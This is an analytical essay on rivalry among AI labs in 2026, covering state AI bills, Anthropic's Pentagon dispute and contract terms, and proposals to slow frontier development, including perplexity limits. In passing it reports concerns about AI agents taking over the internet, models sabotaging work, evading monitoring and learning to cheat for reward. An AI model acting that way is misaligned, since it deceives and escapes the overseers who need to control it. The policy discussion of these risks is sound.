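Musk's other case against OpenAI achieved less. xAI accused OpenAI of getting a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal them (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

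### When one company supports a rule that another opposes

A company that says a proposed law is unworkable should be less convincing if a competitor says it can comply. California's SB 1047 was an early test. Under the 2024 bill, developers would have had to write a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to punish a company before any harm occurred, and lawmakers adopted many of them. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk also supported it.

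Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's support for the bill could not resolve this concern about whether the law would protect people. It also did not address OpenAI's main arguments, which were that the federal government should make such rules and that companies might leave California. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed out that OpenAI had not criticized any particular provision in its letter.

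SB 53, which followed in 2025, was narrower and mostly required labs to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would write the leading labs' existing practices into law. This was a strong argument, since all five main labs already had a framework, but OpenAI had complained about duplicate rules, not about being unable to write a framework. Anthropic's endorsement probably mattered less than the bill's narrower scope and the support of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto.

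The companies split again over state bills in 2026. OpenAI first backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Anthropic opposed because it would have protected labs from liability for some catastrophes. Anthropic's opposition meant that OpenAI could not present the bill as the view of the whole industry, and it may have contributed to OpenAI's later switch to a different bill. OpenAI's researchers also claim credit for that switch.

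In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Competition over which company is more reasonable can strengthen or weaken a bill. Lawmakers now know that one leading lab accepts regular outside tests, which makes it harder for OpenAI to call them impossible. But OpenAI's endorsement gives lawmakers an easy way to pass a weaker law and still say that the industry supports it.

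xAI has gone to court. It sued to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what data they used for training. A judge refused to suspend the law, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI's main arguments were constitutional, including that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. A competitor that complied would not refute them.

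The companies and their leaders also fund opposing political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, an opposing group, has had at least $75 million, not counting Greg Brockman's canceled second donation. Meta funds its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic's money gives lawmakers who want regulation some protection from Leading the Future's spending. It has not led any rival to stop spending, and it may have given Anthropic's opponents a reason to raise more.

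### When rivals lobby together

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that once the weights are public, a developer cannot withdraw the model, update its safeguards or stop someone from misusing it. OpenAI, which has its own open model, has concentrated on distillation, especially by Chinese companies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI had not explained what that framework would allow.

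Both companies sell access to closed models, so they would gain if the government restricted free alternatives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Advocates of open models told Axios that businesses need such models to avoid depending on a few suppliers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers might lose access to Chinese open models.

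Amodei can be right about safety even if Sacks is also right about the commercial benefit, but the two concerns call for different rules. A safety rule would apply to any model above some level of dangerous capability, including closed ones, and would not restrict weaker open models. A rule that restricted models because of where they came from, or because they were free, would protect the closed labs without clearly making anyone safer. When the companies issued their warnings, the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models to compare foreign ones against.

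Open models limit what the closed labs can charge, so joint lobbying against open models could weaken that constraint on the labs' market position. The big labs may also end up writing more of their own rules. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Customers had already sued several labs that month, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down.

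### How far to trust a competitor's criticism

A competitor's complaint is weak evidence until someone checks it, because the competitor might have made it even if it were false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has skipped an important test, and that a rival would accuse it 90% of the time if it had and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The accusation then raises the probability only to 60%. Suppose instead that the accusation came from an independent evaluator, who would make it 60% of the time if the lab had skipped the test and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The probability would then rise from 50% to 86%.

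A rival's motive stops mattering once people can check its claim. Anyone could see that Grok 4 had no system card, so it didn't matter that Barak, who criticized the omission, worked for OpenAI. Musk's claims about what OpenAI's founders intended were much harder to verify, and his ownership of xAI counted against him. A company that wants its criticism to have an effect should therefore publish evidence that others can test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's models.

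Some of this criticism might never appear without a commercial motive. Charities and former staff could not have paid for Musk's years of litigation, and few outsiders have the staff to test a frontier model as thoroughly as another lab can. Self-interest also leads companies to look for one another's weaknesses, which an overworked regulator might not do.

Competition gives a lab a motive to criticize its rivals only for faults it does not share. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that no company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. A lab that criticized a competitor for this would invite the same criticism.

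## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and how its rivals responded

A lab risks little by criticizing a rival, but when it turns down a customer, it loses a sale that a rival can take. In February 2026, Anthropic turned down the US military while several competitors were ready to step in. The dispute is the best available test of whether one lab's refusal has any effect when others will supply what it won't.

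### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract, because it couldn't see how the military used Claude and couldn't change or switch off a model after handing it over.

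That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). But a promise to obey the law would not have prevented all monitoring of Americans. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk* explains that the military may not spy on Americans but may analyze commercial data about them, such as records of where they go and which websites they visit. The Pentagon told Anthropic it wanted to analyze such data.

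The government's case was about who should decide how the military uses a critical system. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of such a system. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also complained that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its two bans.

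### The deadline and the penalties

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. The government did not dispute this account. It is unusually direct evidence that rivalry put pressure on Anthropic, because Hegseth used the other labs' willingness to supply the military as a reason for Anthropic to give in.

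Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the act applies to companies that are essential to national security. The second threat suggests that Hegseth doubted the other vendors could easily replace Claude.

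Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including nonmilitary work.

The lost contract was worth $200 million, less than one day's revenue at Anthropic's November 2026 run rate. The order to contractors was a far greater threat, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The formal notice in March was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as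 a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft kept working with Anthropic on other projects, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

### OpenAI signs, then amends

On the day of the deadline, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. That evening he announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified network. The contract allowed use "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected.

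The next day, OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon to show that it had protected the same principles. They barred the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, or for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Both bans relied mainly on existing rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

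Within days, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on February 28 were almost four times the previous day's. Claude reached the top of Apple's US download chart that day. OpenAI staff also objected, and some had signed an open letter asking their leaders to take the same position as Anthropic.

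On March 2 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to rush the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said the company would add wording to the contract that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second new sentence would apply the ban to tracking people with personal data bought from companies. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the system without a further agreement.

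Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on March 7. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation. She left five days after Altman announced the changes, so her resignation did not cause them, but it shows they did not satisfy everyone at the company.

### Whether rivalry caused the amendment

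The best evidence that Anthropic's refusal influenced OpenAI is the sentence about purchased data. Anthropic had objected that the law let the government analyze such data, and OpenAI's critics could point to this gap because Anthropic had already refused to accept it. OpenAI moved to close the gap three days after signing.

xAI offers a useful comparison. Days before the deadline, Axios reported that Musk's company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. No comparable boycott followed, and xAI announced no changes. Anthropic had not yet been punished, so few people were paying attention to the phrase. OpenAI accepted the same standard hours after the government cut off a competitor for rejecting it, and unhappy customers could download that competitor's app. But OpenAI also had far more users than xAI and a staff more inclined to protest, so timing may not explain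 the whole difference.

The customers who left probably affected OpenAI more through publicity than through lost revenue, because even by the campaign's own count, the boycott involved fewer than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Staff pressure, lawyers' criticism of the contract and Altman's stated wish to calm the dispute may also have influenced OpenAI, which has published no internal record of how it weighed them. Amodei's memo probably did not influence the company, because the press did not publish it until March 4.

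Anthropic's refusal probably constrained OpenAI's conduct. Without it, OpenAI might well have signed the same contract, attracted little attention, and had no reason to reopen it. But the refusal also gave OpenAI the chance to replace Anthropic, so rivalry contributed to both the hurried contract and its correction.

Within three days, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that resembled one it had punished Anthropic for demanding. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded from this and other evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's wording barely restricted the Pentagon. The ban covers only intentional surveillance and is tied to existing law, so it might not stop analysts from collecting Americans'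 data while investigating foreigners.

### How the contracts compare

Google signed later. In April 2026 The Information reported that its classified contract allowed any lawful government purpose. The known terms of the four companies differ most in how firmly they limit the two disputed uses:

| Company | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Company's means of control |
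|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms it refused to give up | Most military and intelligence work | Mass surveillance banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Contract only |
| OpenAI, as amended in March | All lawful purposes | Intentional surveillance banned, including with purchased data | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Contract, its own filters, staff with clearances |
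| Google, April | Any lawful government purpose | Mass surveillance "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operations; must help adjust filters on request |
| xAI, February | All lawful uses | No published limit | No published limit | None published |

Legal experts judged Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's. The phrase "should not" describes what the parties intend, and a court might not treat it as a duty. The mention of human oversight could also allow both uses as long as someone supervises them. OpenAI can at least refuse to change its own, whereas Google agreed to help the government adjust Google's filters.

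Google faced much less criticism than OpenAI had in February. By the time Google agreed to its terms, two competitors had accepted similar permissions and Anthropic's refusal was two months old. This suggests that a rival's example puts pressure on a lab mainly while the public is watching, and that each company that accepts weaker terms makes those terms seem more normal for the next. The comparison is limited because OpenAI released only extracts, Google's terms come from a press report, and xAI has published nothing.

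Anthropic's written terms were the strictest but the hardest to enforce. OpenAI's contract permits more, but its filters might block some forbidden requests that Anthropic would never have known about. Outsiders cannot check whether the filters would do so in a classified system.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

Google's employees had once pushed the company to give up a military contract. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned, over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped both pledges in February 2025.

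In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google went ahead with its contract.

The staff may have lost this time partly because the Pentagon had other willing suppliers. Managers could argue that a refusal would cost Google business and change nothing, since OpenAI and xAI had already signed. But the staff won in 2018 even though the Pentagon had alternatives then too, and Palantir, a data company, took over much of the work.

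Other differences explain the outcome at least as well. The 4,000 signers in 2018 were nearly 5% of Google's workforce, while the later 600 were about 0.3% of a workforce more than twice as large. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. A company could probably have ignored such a small protest with or without competitors.

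### Support from rival companies' employees

In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI asked both companies' leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. By February 27, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed. By March 2, there were nearly 900 signatures, about 800 of them from Google.

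The difficulty described in the letter was real, because the Pentagon needed only one supplier and a joint refusal therefore had to include every capable lab. If each of four labs independently had an 80% chance of holding out, all four would hold out only 41% of the time. In this case a joint refusal was already impossible, because xAI had accepted the standard before the letter appeared. OpenAI then signed with the Pentagon on the same day that its staff were collecting signatures for the letter.

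Employees of rival labs also supported Anthropic in court. In March, 37 people from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit in California. Judge Lin later counted 38 people from major AI companies who supported such a brief. A similar group filed in the separate Washington case on March 13 and again on April 22, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the briefs did not commit their employers to a position.

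The brief argued that the government's penalties discouraged experts from discussing how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Lin cited it when she found that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, but the government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably did not change the result. It does show that some employees were willing to defend a competitor under their own names, whereas the four OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter on whistleblowing had stayed anonymous.

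### How long it took to replace Claude

OpenAI signed within hours, but the military needed months to stop using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in American operations in Iran. Scientific American reported that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any substitute had to pass strict security reviews before it could handle classified data. Operators who had spent months learning Claude's typical mistakes would have to learn those of another model.

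In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed ran out around the end of August. On September 10, Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reported that 90% of the classified AI work had left Anthropic. The next day, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the rest would follow within weeks.

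Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed full replacement by about seven months, even though OpenAI took only hours to sign. But a replacement could do the disputed work as soon as the Pentagon approved it, before Claude was removed from every other system, so the delay did not protect Americans from surveillance for seven months.

Anthropic also kept some influence where its rivals had no equivalent product. In April it announced Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. That month Amodei met senior White House officials, and the NSA and NASA began using the model, according to news reports cited by the court. At the time, another part of the government was calling the company a danger to national security. A lab is safest refusing a powerful customer when that customer cannot get something as good elsewhere, and a close competitor removes this protection.

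### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has forced a frontier lab to take its best model off the market, which no rival has done. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw both, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1.

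Competition has affected Anthropic much less than the government has. Customers who could go to OpenAI needed more than two months to get Anthropic to soften its data retention rule, and the company kept selling Fable 5 in the meantime. The government needed three days, and Anthropic could not avoid the order by improving its terms or explaining itself to customers.

Constraining a lab does not always make it more careful. In February the government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models, and in June it restricted models that Anthropic wanted to sell more widely. Both actions limited the company, but only the second held back a technology that might be dangerous. Rivals may also make such restrictions easier to impose, because American businesses can switch to another lab's model when officials withdraw one, though no published document shows that officials considered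 this.

### The lawsuits and contracts at the end of 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws to label it a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Lin suspended the government's penalties on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against the company's speech and given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had mainly argued that Anthropic could secretly disable or change Claude during a war. By August, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden, and relied instead on the claim that it could not trust the company.

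The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the label. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the label 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued presence in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law behind the label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

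The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Government agencies cannot enforce Trump's and Hegseth's February orders, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the restriction covers contractors only when they use Claude for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling also leaves every agency free to choose another supplier for lawful reasons, so even a complete victory would not bring Anthropic's contract back.

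On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The administration was divided over the ban. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

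The September ruling also matters to the other labs. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. OpenAI, Google and xAI kept their agreements with the Pentagon. If any of them later objects to how the military uses its models, its managers will know that a competitor can take over the work and that refusing may get their company labeled a supply chain risk too.

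## Attempts to slow down together in 2026

Competitors took over the military work that Anthropic refused, and a lab that slows its research alone can similarly lose customers, recruits and influence over future rules. A competitor may also soon build the dangerous model that the lab held back. By the summer of 2026, leaders and staff at several labs were saying publicly that AI development might have to slow down, and that slowing down alone was too risky for any lab.

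Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each lab would keep racing even if it knew that the others had stopped, so only an enforced rule could slow any of them. But a lab that fears a catastrophe may be willing to slow down if its rivals do the same, as in one of the models of a race. Such labs would still need a way to check that the others were slowing down too, and several of the 2026 proposals were meant to provide one.

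### The June proposal and the July petition

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company loosely modeled its proposal on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. It said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the plan could work only if both the United States and China joined.

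Under these conditions, Anthropic did not have to do anything until everyone else agreed. Five days after making the proposal, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down. The release does not prove him right, because a company that believed pausing alone would achieve nothing would also keep releasing models.

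According to Kahn (2026), OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which it disclosed in July. OpenAI evidently could stop without any promise from its rivals, but it did so because of its own accident, and by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd", Axios reported.

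On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical or political tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

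The petition asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so a company could support it without changing its plans. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Their support made it safe for employees to sign. When employees warned about AI's dangers without their companies' backing in 2024, only thirteen signed, several anonymously.

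### Amodei's September plan

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

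Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders verify any later promise to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

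He also wrote that a coordinated plan would give labs this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan easier for all of them to accept, but it benefits the leading lab most, since a joint slowdown tends to preserve the current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. But according to Karpf, Altman and Musk also responded favorably, although their companies had less to gain from preserving the order.

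In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, the state lawmakers who wrote what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged all the labs to go further and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Rivalry has limited what outside evaluators can tell the public. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it extensive access. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. A competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic's promises would therefore have to rely on METR's judgment.

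### Perplexity as a shared limit

Labs that want to slow down together also need to agree on how to measure speed. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

Suppose a model reads a three-word sentence one word at a time and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Dividing 1 by each probability gives 2, 4 and 8. Their product is 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same three words probabilities of 80%, 50% and 40%, for a perplexity of about 1.8. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity,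 which is the pretraining loss.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematical model, and the range where OpenAI expects further abilities is close to 2.

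Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the newer rate, compared with more than three years at the older one.

Pachocki proposed that labs set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. For example, labs might promise not to train a model below 0.70 until their monitoring could catch a certain share of deliberate sabotage. He admitted that the published figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

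On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve in response. He called Pachocki's article valuable but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes:

- **It misses much of what makes a model capable.** After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. This can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss.
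- **Labs can manipulate it.** The way a lab sets up its training, or formats the test, can change the number.
- **It could push labs toward something riskier.** A lab that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can also teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models support the objection about capability:

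| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic also objected that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

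Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.70 at Anthropic. Outsiders can compare how fast the two labs' loss curves fall, but not their levels. The labs could agree on a shared sample of text, but they would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such a limit worthwhile but weaker than other options. They note that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so a lab could pass off a powerful system as a weak one. They still think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

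Anthropic would rather track several things, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers, but people can disagree about how to measure them. Using perplexity as one of several limits would probably work best, and both Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues seem open to that. However, the labs have not agreed on any limit and have so far exchanged only information.

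### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for an agreement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage announcing the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the model. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

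Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on still more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this wait as a small first step toward a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and suggests that the legal version start at 60 to 90 days.

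Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made a separate calculation with the project's latest model, so the two sets of results are not independent:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
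|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

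The estimate of two to three days assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models, so the run that starts in January should use better methods than a November run would have, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The figure is a median and covers only the pretraining delay, not the transfer of staff. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that labs apply the waits continuously. Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

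If Lifland is right, the delay gives the public little extra time, but it also sets Anthropic back less than six weeks. The main harm to the company would be commercial, since customers would get a better product later. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though news of the delay may not explain the whole rise. Better security would still be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later, because the model would be harder to steal.

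### Whether any rival slowed down

There is no public evidence that a rival delayed a training run because Anthropic had done so. Anthropic announced its decision only at the end of November, and a rival's response could take months to become visible. OpenAI's July halt came before Anthropic's delay and had a different cause.

Anthropic may have slowed down after an incident at OpenAI. By September 2 it had announced what former OpenAI employee Steven Adler described to Fortune (2026) as "temporary pace changes." Adler welcomed them but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify across the field. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. But he also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic, so the company had its own reasons to slow down.

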